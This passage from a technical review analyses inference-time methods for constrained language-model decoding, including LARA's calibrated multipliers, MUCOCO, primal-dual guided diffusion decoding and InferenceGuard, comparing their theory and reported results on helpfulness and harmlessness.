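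The proof also bounds the expected cost, which matters more to a user than the multiplier. The slope of g is the budget τ minus the expected cost, and the estimated slope is within ε of the true slope everywhere on the interval. If λ̂ is below Λ, the estimated slope at λ̂ is zero, or positive if λ̂ = 0, so the tilted policy's expected cost can exceed τ by at most ε. This holds without the limit on the curvature, which may be tiny at large multipliers.

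### Best-of-N and the exact optimum

This theory describes the tilted policy over complete responses, which nobody can sample from exactly. LARA's main decoder is best-of-N, with N = 20 and r − λc as the score. Chittepu and colleagues write that for such methods the calibrated multiplier "corresponds directly to the expected-cost constrained optimum". This is only approximately true, because best-of-N is a different policy from the tilted one.

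The example with two prompts shows how different the two policies can be. At λ = 1, every response has the same combined score. If calibration returned 1.01, the tilted policy's average harmlessness would change only from 0.5 to 0.5015. Best-of-20 would choose C, the most harmless response, whenever it was among the 20 samples, and its average harmlessness would be 0.997. At λ = 0.99, it would choose A whenever A was sampled, and the average would be 0.003. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, so a small change in λ can reverse its choice.

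With real prompts, the choice changes at a different λ for each set of samples, so the average cost changes gradually. Chittepu and colleagues tested best-of-20 with a small Llama model at several budgets. The introduction to Lagrange multipliers quoted some of their results, and the table gives all of them, with costs rounded to two decimals.

| Budget τ | Measured average cost | Margin below budget | Multiplier λ |
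|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | −3.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| −3.00 | −3.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −3.50 | −3.64 | 0.14 | 0.066 |
| −3.75 | −3.89 | 0.14 | 0.266 |
| −4.00 | −4.13 | 0.13 | 0.605 |
| −4.25 | −4.38 | 0.13 | 1.662 |
| −4.50 | −4.52 | 0.02 | 17.4 |
| −5.00 | none | none | infeasible |

The measured cost met every feasible budget. In all five rows with a positive multiplier, the cost was below the budget, in four of them by 0.13 or 0.14, whereas at an exact optimum it would equal the budget. With no multiplier, best-of-20 had an average cost of −3.503, which already meets the budget of −3.50.

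Chittepu and colleagues say that any multiplier smaller than the calibrated one violates the constraint, but the table contradicts this. Interpolating between its rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42 would have met a budget of −4.00, whereas LARA used 0.605. The extra weight on harmlessness reduces helpfulness somewhat.

There are at least two likely reasons for the caution. One is the use of the 97.5th percentile, which deliberately raises the multiplier. The other is that calibration spreads its weights over all 20 responses, while best-of-20 always takes the top one, so at the same λ, best-of-20 will usually have a lower cost than calibration predicts. As β approaches zero, the calibration weights concentrate on the top response and the prediction becomes exact for best-of-20.

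This also explains a warning in the paper that N should be at least as large as the number of responses per prompt used in calibration. With only five responses to choose from, best-of-N would find fewer low-cost responses than calibration assumed, and the cost could exceed the budget.

The sample size probably also explains why the budget of −5.00 was infeasible. No matter how large λ is, calibration can at best choose the lowest-cost of the 20 responses to each prompt, and the average cost of those responses was evidently above −5.00. With 128 responses per prompt, the lowest costs would be lower, so the reference model itself may be able to meet this budget.

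Best-of-N has an exact optimality property, though a different one from the tilted policy's. For a given λ, choosing the sample with the highest r − λc maximizes the average of r − λc, so no other way of choosing among the same samples has a higher average reward at the same or a lower average cost. In the row for τ = −4.00, best-of-20 therefore made the best possible selection for a budget of −4.13.

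A user who plans to use best-of-20 could calibrate for it directly. For each trial λ, a program would pick the top response to each of the 2,000 calibration prompts and average their costs. With the samples fixed, raising λ never increases the cost of the chosen response, so binary search would still work. This version needs no β, and the average cost would come very close to the budget on the calibration prompts.

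### Comparison with fine-tuning and other decoders

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They first trained both models to follow instructions and used the results as reference models. They then trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The budget was −4 for Llama, because its reference model already had a low average cost, and 0.8 for Qwen, because it needed a looser limit.

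The Llama comparison used 1,024 test prompts. Each decoder ran with no multiplier, with the calibrated multiplier of 0.6, and with a larger multiplier of 2.0. The comparison also included two fine-tuning methods, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. SafeDPO trains directly on preference pairs modified to account for safety, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

The researchers scored the responses with a separate reward model and cost model, each with seven billion parameters. By these scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Without a multiplier, best-of-20's responses were much more harmful, and with λ = 2.0 they lost helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness.

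Safe RLHF had the best balance of all. Training it took four A100 GPUs, whereas LARA left the language model unchanged. But LARA still needs trained reward and cost models, and best-of-20 generates 20 responses for every one the user sees. Over enough requests, this extra generation will use more compute than fine-tuning once.

The evidence for other models is more limited. The Qwen comparison used 256 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chittepu and colleagues checked that the calibrated multiplier met the budget but did not compare it with other methods.

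### Why the token-level decoders did poorly

LARA can also supply r − λc to decoders that steer one token at a time. The researchers tried three: ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q (a version of Controlled Decoding). All three were more harmless than the reference model but less helpful.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, identify a flaw in ARGS, which scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained only on complete ones. They prove that such a model can fit its training data perfectly while giving any scores at all to unfinished responses, because the training loss depends only on the scores of complete ones.

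In their example, the reward model gives zero to every fragment and the correct score to the finished response. A decoder using this model would write every token except the last exactly as the reference model does. In practice, a neural network will not score all fragments as zero, but nothing in its training makes the scores predict how a response will end.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains on response fragments, giving each the preference label of the complete response. Chittepu and colleagues object that this label may not fit the fragment. A good response and a bad one may even begin with the same words.

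Errors in individual labels can average out, which weakens the objection. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that a full response starting with one would beat a full response starting with the other. If the fragments are identical, their scores are equal. But these probabilities describe the continuations in the training data, and the decoder may continue a fragment quite differently.

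Token-level decoding would not match LARA's theory exactly even if fragments were scored perfectly, because computing the tilted policy's exact next-token probabilities requires a sum over every possible continuation. Rashid and colleagues show that PARGS follows a ratio of two tilted policies, one for fragments of the current length and one for fragments a token shorter. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call their multiplier a heuristic for token-level decoders and do not guarantee that the budget will hold.

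Errors in the scores may also do more damage when a decoder applies the scores at every token. In the experiments, the decoder considered 50 candidate tokens at each step and multiplied each candidate's probability by the exponential of twice its combined score. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the largest of 50 will average about 2.25 points, which multiplies that token's odds by about 90 relative to a token with no error. The decoder could easily choose an unsuitable word this way and would then have to continue from it. Best-of-N avoids this because the scores don't affect which tokens the reference model chooses as it writes each response.

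Rashid and colleagues had already found best-of-N hard to beat. They compared decoders on dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows average rewards over 100 prompts, with standard errors of up to about 0.3.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
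| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS and best-of-10 were about equal on summaries, but best-of-10 was far ahead on the other two tasks. GPT-4 evaluation on dialogue gave a similar result, with PARGS beating best-of-10 on 36% of prompts, tying on 11% and losing on 53%.

In these results, unlike LARA's, all the token-level decoders improved on the reference model, and Controlled Decoding was the weakest of them instead of the strongest. Rashid and colleagues used a different version of Controlled Decoding, trained on the final scores of sampled responses, and they scored responses with a single reward and no separate cost. The poor helpfulness in LARA's experiments may therefore depend on the particular scorers and settings as well as on steering token by token.

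Token-level decoding can require much less computation than best-of-N. With a reward model about a twentieth the size of the language model and ten candidates per token, Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS adds 47% to the computation of ordinary decoding. Best-of-10 adds 900%. ARGS and PARGS lose much of this advantage under LARA's settings, because scoring 50 candidates with two scorers takes 100 evaluations per token. CD-Q requires less computation because one pass through each scorer covers the whole vocabulary.

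### Two judges that disagree about λ

Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to rate the same responses from 1 to 10, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe RLHF again scored highest, and best-of-20 scored about the same as SafeDPO. But changing the multiplier from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 barely changed the ratings of best-of-20. On these ratings alone, LARA's calibration would appear to have no effect with its best decoder.

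To find out why, the researchers computed the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and multipliers. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. They conclude that both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings largely reflect a single judgment of overall quality. Such a judge would miss a trade of helpfulness for harmlessness, because the loss in one would cancel the gain in the other. They therefore recommend the dedicated models for testing constraints.

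The correlations alone do not show which judge is right. Random errors in the dedicated scorers would also lower the correlation, and these scorers make many errors. They appear to be the "unified" models that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. On test data, the reward model agreed with human rankings 73.95% of the time and the cost model 70.44%. Some real correlation is also plausible, since a response that gives dangerous medical advice is both harmful and unhelpful.

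The Safe RLHF study offers some support for treating the qualities separately. Its annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. GPT-4 and human judges also mostly agreed about how much the models had improved on each quality, so the problem with GPT-4o-mini may be specific to that model, the instructions it was given or the small differences it had to detect.

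The finding also raises doubt about SITAlign's evaluation, which relied on GPT-4 to judge harmlessness, the constrained quality. If GPT-4 mixed helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness would have raised its harmlessness ratings too, and its 50% win-tie rate would overstate how harmless its responses were.

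## Methods that update multipliers during generation

Some methods keep adjusting the same multiplier as they generate a text, raising it while the text misses its threshold and lowering it once the text passes. MUCOCO does this while revising a complete draft by gradient descent. Primal-dual guided decoding does it in diffusion models, which fill in many positions of a text at once. By contrast, LARA fixes its multiplier before generation starts, and SITAlign computes new ones from scratch at every token.

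### MUCOCO: gradient steps on a draft

Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, look for the most probable output of a language model that stays within several cost limits:

minimise over y: −log π_ref(y|x)

subject to: c_i(y) ≤ τ_i for every i

They write f_i and ε_i for c_i and τ_i. A cost can be any differentiable function of the whole sentence. For formality, the cost is the negative log of the probability that a classifier gives to "formal". A limit of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 requires that probability to be at least 0.5.

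Tokens are discrete, so a program cannot change them by small steps. MUCOCO therefore represents each position k by a vector y_k of probabilities over the vocabulary. The models read the most probable token at each position, while the gradients change the vectors. With the Lagrangian

L(y,λ) = −log π_ref(y|x) + Σ_i λ_i·( c_i(y) − τ_i ),

each step makes two updates:

y_k ← y_k·exp( −η_1·∂L/∂y_k ), renormalised, at every position k

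λ_i ← max{ 0, λ_i + η_2·( c_i(y) − τ_i ) }

The draft moves down the gradient of L and the multipliers move up it. η_1 and η_2 are step sizes.

Multipliers updated this way tend to overshoot. A draft with a formality probability of 0.1 has a cost of 2.30, so with η_2 = 2, the value used in the experiments, λ grows by 3.2 per step. If the probability then jumps to 0.9, λ shrinks by only 1.2 per step, so the growth from ten steps of violation takes about 27 steps to undo. During those steps, the large multiplier keeps pushing the draft towards formality at the expense of everything else.

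To dampen these swings, Kumar and colleagues weight each cost by λ_i + d·(c_i − τ_i), with d = 1, when they update the draft, so the weight reacts immediately to the current violation. As printed, the weight can turn negative when a draft is well within its limit, which would push the cost back up, so an implementation has to clip it at zero. The extra term has the same effect on the draft as adding a quadratic penalty, (d/2)·(c_i − τ_i)², to the Lagrangian, which makes it an augmented Lagrangian.

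The penalty has a second benefit because MUCOCO looks for one text instead of a distribution. In the earlier example, no fixed weights select token B, which scores 0.4 on both objectives, but the penalty makes it possible to select B. With a threshold of 0.4 for Q_2, each token's value is Q_1 + λ·(Q_2 − 0.4) − (d/2)·(Q_2 − 0.4)². If λ = 1 and d = 3, A gets 0.36, B gets 0.40 and C gets 0.06, so B is selected.

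Early experiments produced disfluent sentences that satisfied the classifiers, so MUCOCO starts with loose limits and tightens them between steps 40 and 80. It always runs 100 steps, then keeps the intermediate draft that meets the most limits, choosing the most probable one if there is a tie. The output length is fixed during each search, so MUCOCO repeats the procedure for 11 lengths around that of an ordinary output.

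### What the gradient search achieved

One experiment compared methods for rewriting 1,312 informal sentences in formal English. These included FUDGE, a decoder that reweights the candidates for each next token with a classifier trained on unfinished sentences.

| Method and constraints | Fluent | Formal | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting model alone | 91% | 78% | 0.69 |
| FUDGE, formality | 90% | 85% | 0.71 |
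| MUCOCO, formality | 89% | 93% | 0.67 |
| MUCOCO, two similarity measures | 92% | 87% | 0.73 |
| MUCOCO, all three | 93% | 92% | 0.71 |

With all three constraints, MUCOCO kept nearly all of the gain in formality without losing content.

Translation from French was harder. The test set contained only sentences that ordinary decoding had translated informally. When MUCOCO constrained both formality and similarity to the source, a separate classifier judged 23% of its translations formal, against 6% for FUDGE. For the rest, either the search did not meet its formality limit, or it satisfied its own classifier without making the English formal. Two annotators compared 100 of MUCOCO's translations with ordinary ones. When they agreed, they preferred MUCOCO's 37% of the time and the ordinary ones 18% of the time.

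The search was also slow because every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model and all the scorers. About 1,200 sentences took 90 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE and 2 to 5 minutes for ordinary decoding.

### Successors that gave up the multipliers

In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) kept the multiplier updates but replaced each vocabulary-sized vector with a token embedding, the much shorter vector that a language model uses internally. Their method, MuCoLa, also adds random noise to each step so that repeated runs give different texts. On the same hardware, the vocabulary-sized version ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens, while the embedding version reached 500.

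MuCoLa's main test used 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and MuCoLa for 8.8%. The best competing decoder, DExperts, did so for 11.8%, and human judges rated it and MuCoLa about equal on toxicity and fluency. However, MuCoLa was 15 to 20 times slower than next-token generation, and its 50-token outputs often ended in repetition. When the researchers required both positive sentiment and a word typical of negative text, about 90% of runs failed.

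Some researchers argue that the multipliers fall to zero once the text meets its limits, leaving an ordinary sample from the language model. But this only happens if the text can stay within the limits without the multipliers, because a limit that binds needs its multiplier to stay positive.

*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) attributes the slowness to updating all the positions without accounting for how each token depends on the ones before it. BOLT instead learns an adjustment to the model's scores at each position and regenerates the whole text from left to right after each update. In a test of sentiment control, it produced 13.8 tokens per second against MuCoLa's 0.8, and human judges found its text the most fluent in 74% of cases. A separate classifier detected the intended sentiment in 80% of BOLT's texts and 87% of MuCoLa's.

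Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, say another cause is that small moves in a continuous space rarely change any tokens. Their method picks actual tokens as targets and regenerates the text, favoring words close in meaning to those targets. They report that it decodes twice as fast as earlier methods of this type. Both methods use fixed weights, so the user again has to tune them.

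### A running multiplier in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts from L blank positions. At each denoising step, it predicts a distribution over the vocabulary for every blank and fills some of the blanks by sampling from their distributions. In the models considered here, filled positions never change.

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) enforces constraints by running an optimisation loop within every denoising step. The loop solves an augmented Lagrangian problem, using relaxed tokens much as MUCOCO does. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also runs a loop like this at each step, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model's own proposal and a penalty for edits outside a chosen region.

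Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, avoid the inner loop by restricting the constraint to a sum. Each token z contributes a known amount u(z), and the total must reach a threshold b:

minimise over π: KL(π‖π_ref)

subject to: E_π[ Σ_ℓ u(y_ℓ) ] ≥ b, summing over positions ℓ

The paper uses b for the contribution and R for the threshold. There is no reward to maximise, so the primary objective is to stay close to the model. In the text experiment, u is 1 for 18 ocean words such as "whale" and 0 for everything else, and a children's story must contain at least 10 of them.

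For a fixed multiplier the solution is again a tilt, proportional to π_ref(z)·exp( λ·u(z) ). In practice, the program adds λ·u(z) to the token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. After each denoising step, it recalculates

λ = λ_start·exp( −η·G ), where G = Σ over filled positions of ( u(y_ℓ) − b/L ).

G measures whether the text is ahead of or behind an even pace. With 256 positions, a threshold of 10 and η = 2, every ordinary token raises λ by 8%, and every ocean word cuts it by 85%. The multiplier returns to its starting value when about one token in 26 is an ocean word. The formal constraint applies to an average over stories, but G counts the ocean words in the current story, so each story gets its own sequence of multipliers.

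### A useful bound and an empty one

When every position is full, G equals the total contribution minus b. Rearranging the update rule then gives an exact relation:

shortfall = log( λ_end/λ_start ) / η

A text can fall far short only if its multiplier becomes very large, but a very large multiplier makes contributing tokens almost certain. Tomasi and colleagues use this to bound the expected shortfall by

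(1/η)·log( (η+1)·D / (u_max − b/L) ),

where D is the range of the model's log-probabilities and u_max is the largest contribution. For the ocean stories, if D is 20, the limit is about 2 words at η = 2. At η = 0.1 it is 31 words, more than the entire threshold. The proof also assumes that λ starts at 1, and a smaller starting value adds log(1/λ_start)/η to the limit.

Their second theorem bounds the regret, which is how far the objective falls below that of the best possible choice. One term in the bound is (λ_start/η)·exp( η·L·T·max|u − b/L| ), where T is the number of denoising steps. With 256 positions, 256 steps and η = 2, this term has about 54,700 digits. A tighter proof could use the fact that λ never exceeds exp(η·b) times its starting value, but that factor is still nearly 500 million here.

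Tomasi and colleagues report that the bound held at 96.9% of steps in a test run, where the total objective was −936 and the limit was −1,281. This limit is too close to the objective to include the exponential term, so they probably tested an intermediate inequality from the proof.

### Results at almost no extra cost

The researchers trained a 142-million-parameter diffusion model on children's stories and a smaller one on drug-like molecules, written as strings of symbols. The molecules needed a molecular weight of at least 350. The KL column shows how much overall word frequencies differ from those of the unconstrained model.

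| Method | Stories that pass | Average ocean words | KL, stories | Molecules that pass | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0 | 29.4% | 1.00 |
| Fixed bias | 81.9% | 19.2 | 0.706 | 41.4% | 1.03 |
| Trained classifier | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.127 | 42.8% | 1.09 |
| Constrained Discrete Diffusion | 38.0% | 8.1 | 0.221 | 42.2% | 7.28 |
| Primal-dual | 92.1% | 11.0 | 0.420 | 48.5% | 1.03 |

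The fixed bias is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same tilt with a constant multiplier. It put nearly twice as many ocean words as necessary into the average story, and 18% of its stories still had too few. With the running multiplier, word counts stayed close to the threshold and fewer stories fell short. A stronger fixed bias would help more stories meet the threshold, but it would also add even more surplus words.

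In the molecule experiment, 49.9% of the primal-dual outputs were valid molecules, down from 59.9% without constraints. Invalid strings cannot pass, so the passing outputs all came from the valid molecules, about 97% of which met the threshold, compared with about half without constraints. The valid primal-dual molecules had an average weight of 473, far above the 350 required.

Adding a second constraint requires only a second multiplier. When the molecules also had to contain at least eight nitrogen or oxygen atoms, 34.4% of outputs met both thresholds, compared with 27.0% for a fixed bias. Validity fell to 35.9%. The step sizes needed rescaling because atomic masses are much larger numbers than atom counts.

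If the program compares the count with the full threshold from the start, λ reaches its ceiling at the first step. At η = 2, every story passes but contains nearly 22 ocean words on average. The program cannot remove words it has already placed, and next-token generation has the same limitation.

On LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, the method met the word count every time, but the text was often unreadable, with strings of "ocean ocean ocean". The unconstrained model already tended to repeat itself, and the added bias made this worse.

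### From word counts to reward thresholds

The method takes little compute because u is a table that exists before generation starts. The rest of the story does not affect whether a token is an ocean word, so the program can apply the tilt and update the count with simple additions. There is no such table for a reward model, because it scores only finished responses.

A reward can still be written as a sum. Let V_2(s) be the expected final harmlessness of a partial response s under a stated policy. If token z contributes Q_2(s,z) − V_2(s), the contributions sum to the final score minus V_2 of the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel. Suppose V_2 is −15 for the prompt, −18 after "You can stop taking the tablets", and −8 after "once your doctor agrees". The two phrases contribute −3 and +10, and the final score is −8.

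The running total is then simply V_2(s), and a next-token version of the update would be

λ = λ_start·exp( −η·( V_2(s) − b_2 ) ).

This version does not need to know the response's length in advance, because V_2 includes a forecast of the rest. But the contributions have to come from rollouts or a trained value network, which brings back most of SITAlign's computation. Once a program has these values for every candidate token, a few Newton steps can find the exact multiplier for that position, so the running update saves no computation.

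The running update has an advantage when no candidate can meet the threshold. No finite multiplier is then correct, so a search for one will run to the end of its range, while the running update gives a moderate value. With η = 0.1 and a threshold of −12, the fragment worth −18 would multiply λ by 1.8.

The bound on the shortfall does not carry over to reward contributions, because its proof assumes that a token with a large contribution is available at every position, as "whale" always is. Reward contributions average zero under the policy that defines V_2, and at some positions every candidate token may contribute zero.

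MUCOCO doesn't have to score unfinished text, because it always has a complete draft. A method that generates token by token can also score complete drafts if it produces several in turn, as BOLT does. A program could generate a response, score it with each reward model, update the multipliers and generate again. BOLT's fixed weights would become multipliers, and the thresholds would apply to the scores of finished responses. Each answer would require several full generations, plus gradients through reward models that accept the language model's tokens as input.

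## InferenceGuard: a running safety budget instead of a multiplier

Primal-dual guided decoding keeps a running count for each text and turns it into a multiplier. InferenceGuard instead tracks how much of a response's harm budget remains and rejects any candidate text that would exceed it, then picks the most helpful of the remaining candidates. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* that this balances safety and reward better than a multiplier does. They define a response as safe if its total score from a cost model stays within the budget, so harm that the cost model misses does not count.

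### The case against multipliers

Ji and colleagues avoid Lagrangian methods partly because the standard algorithms, such as Safe RLHF, need gradients through the language model. That is true of fine-tuning, but SITAlign and LARA compute their multipliers from scored samples without gradients.

The other reason is that the multiplier needs tuning, which makes it hard to get the most reward while keeping *every* response within the limit. LARA's binary search tunes it automatically, but only for a limit on the average cost. For a limit on every response, there is a stronger argument against multipliers than the one Ji and colleagues make. Tilting never reduces a response's probability to zero, so no finite multiplier can rule out a response over the limit, as in the three-token example at b_2 = 1.

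### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Ji and colleagues describe generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a limit on total cost. The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written before step t. The action is the next token y_t, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The reward r arrives only when the response ends, but the cost model scores the text at every token. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the problem is

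maximise over π: E_π[ γ^T·r(x,y) ]

subject to: E_π[ Σ_t γ^t·c(s_t,y_t) ] ≤ τ

where T is the length of the response. (They write d for τ and minimise a task cost equal to −r.) Unlike the earlier problems, this one has no KL penalty.

The constraint is still on an average. To limit every response, Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget z_t to the state, a technique they adapt from Sauté RL, a reinforcement-learning method of 2022. The budget starts at τ and changes with each token:

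z_{t+1} = ( z_t − c(s_t,y_t) ) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discount by enlarging the remaining budget instead of shrinking later costs. The response keeps its ordinary reward as long as z_t is positive. Once z_t falls to zero or below, the reward becomes minus infinity, or in practice −n for some large n.

Suppose the budget is 10 and γ = 1. The words "You can stop taking the tablets" have a total cost of 7, which leaves 3. If the text continues "as soon as you feel better", with a cost of 5, the budget falls to −2 and the response gets the penalty. If it continues "once your doctor agrees", with a cost of 0, the response keeps its full reward even though it has used 7 of the 10.

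The method assumes that costs are never negative, because a later token with a negative cost could restore an exhausted budget. This assumption makes the constraint stricter than a threshold on the finished response. If the opening words had a cost of 12, the response would count as unsafe even if it ended with "once your doctor agrees" and the whole sentence was harmless advice.

For a robot, the remaining budget is new information, because its current position does not show how much of the budget its earlier moves used. A text already contains every earlier token, so a program could always recompute z_t from it. Storing z_t only saves that computation, while the changed reward enforces the limit.

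### A critic that reads hidden states

InferenceGuard can judge unfinished text with a critic, a small network that predicts how a partial response will turn out. The critic takes as input z_t and the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. The hidden states contain the information the model uses to predict further tokens, and they are already computed, so the critic doesn't have to process the text from scratch. It has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the language models in the experiments.

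To train the critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from the reference model and scored them. At every position in a response, the critic learns to predict whether the budget will last to the end and what the final discounted reward will be. Because the two predictions are separate, a developer can change n without retraining the critic.

Generation then proceeds in blocks:

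1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the partial responses kept so far.
2. Give the penalty to any continuation that the critic considers no more than 50% likely to finish within the budget. Score the others by their predicted reward.
3. If every continuation fails, sample once more, blocking each token at the positions where the failed continuations used it.
4. Keep the best quarter and return to step 1, up to a length of 128 tokens.

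If the reward and cost models can score partial responses, the search can use those scores with or without the critic. A 128-token answer takes about 16,400 generated tokens, or twice that if every block needs a second round. That is 128 to 256 generated tokens for each token kept, compared with the estimate of nearly 2,000 for SITAlign.

### What "almost surely" covers

The safety theorem concerns the problem with the infinite penalty. Suppose this problem has an optimal policy whose expected cost is finite. Then the policy satisfies

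Σ_t γ^t·c(s_t,y_t) ≤ τ almost surely,

and no other policy that satisfies this limit has a higher expected reward.

"Almost surely" means with probability one, though Ji and colleagues also describe it as a probability "approaching one", which is weaker. The probability is over the policy's random choice of tokens for a given prompt, so the policy never produces a response that the cost model scores as over budget. The proof is that if an over-budget response had any positive probability, its infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite, which contradicts the assumption that it is finite. That assumption also excludes any prompt for which no response fits the budget.

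A companion theorem justifies working with hidden states. It shows that an optimal policy exists for every finite n, and that the optimal values approach those of the infinite penalty as n grows. A policy that is optimal for the hidden states is also optimal for the text, at least among policies that depend on the text only through those states. The theorem assumes that

- the hidden states, together with z_t and the next token, determine the task cost and the next hidden states exactly,
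- the task cost, including the penalty, is bounded, non-negative and lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at any point is never above the limit of the values nearby,
- small changes in the hidden states and z_t change the distribution of the next ones only slightly.

The penalty as printed breaks the second assumption when z_t is exactly zero, because the cost there is n but is much lower for budgets just above zero. Applying the penalty only when z_t is negative would fix this and match the constraint, which allows a response to use the whole budget.

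Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so one optimal policy is always to write the highest-reward response that fits the budget. The safety theorem therefore proves little, since that response fits the budget by definition. The hard part is finding it among more than 10^576 possible texts of 128 tokens, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000.

### How the search departs from the theorem

Replacing the infinite penalty with a finite penalty n is the least serious departure. If some response fits the budget, the best policy is still safe for any n well above the range of possible rewards.

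Sampling is a bigger problem. InferenceGuard examines 128 continuations at a time and makes at most two attempts per block. If all of them fail, the algorithm continues with unsafe text, because it has no rule for refusing to answer.

The critic also introduces errors. It predicts how the reference model would finish a response, so it may reject text that the search could have completed safely. The 50% cutoff treats a 49% chance of exceeding the budget the same as a 1% chance, although an infinite penalty would make both unacceptable.

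The scores do not meet the assumptions either. The task cost is minus the reward, and most average rewards in the experiments were between 5 and 10, so the task cost was usually negative. Many average safety costs were also negative. Replacing negative safety costs with zero would satisfy the assumption, but this step is not in the published description.

### Safety rates, reward and waiting time

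Ji and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The safety rate is the share of responses whose total cost stayed within a budget of 10.

| Model | Test prompts | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 94.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF | 98.45% |
| Vicuna-7B | HEx-PHI (330 harmful instructions) | 98.97% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 100% |

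InferenceGuard did best on Beaver-v3, a model already trained with a Lagrange multiplier through Safe RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF has 3,400 test prompts. If the experiment used all of them, a result of 100% is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

The paper's first version, *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (February 2025), compares results for Alpaca and Beaver in detail. Its rate for Alpaca was slightly lower, at 91.04%. The same cost model steered the search and judged the results, so these rates measure how well the search satisfied that model.

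The Lagrangian baselines choose text by r − λc, with λ fixed at 5. The "budget" baselines use the same search procedures but choose text using the safety state instead. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once, and InferenceGuard use 128 candidates in every row.

| Alpaca-7B | Reward | Average cost | Safety rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
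| ARGS, multiplier | 3.21 | −0.85 | 75.8% | 111 |
| Best-of-500, multiplier | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Best-of-500, budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |

On Alpaca, the biggest improvement seems to come from the second round of sampling with blocked tokens, which the theorem does not cover. Beam search with the budget had a safety rate of 58.9%. InferenceGuard without the critic mainly adds this second round, and it reached 88.1%. Including the critic added only three points.

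Blocking tokens probably makes the text less fluent, since the failed continuations will have used many of the most natural words. One of InferenceGuard's refusals warned that "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". ARGS had a worse problem. Most of its answers were very short, which kept their total cost low, and some published examples are incoherent.

Beaver needed less correction.

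| Beaver-7B-v3 | Reward | Average cost | Safety rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

Ji and colleagues say that InferenceGuard takes no longer than ordinary beam search. This holds for Beaver, but on Alpaca it took nearly twice as long as beam search with the budget, probably because it had to resample more often. It was about 65 times slower than the reference model on Alpaca and 33 times slower on Beaver. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes the next-token scores of two models, reports slowdowns of about two to five times for itself and a contrastive decoding method, though on different models and hardware.

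Ji and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but InferenceGuard seems to lack independent tests so far. *Safety Game*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, addresses the same conflict without access to the model's internals. It treats the choice between safe but uninformative answers and helpful but risky ones as a two-player game and solves the game by linear programming during generation.

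### The reply open to a Lagrangian method

Ji and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods keep average costs reasonable but break the safety limit, and that they lose reward by being too cautious with answers that are already safe.

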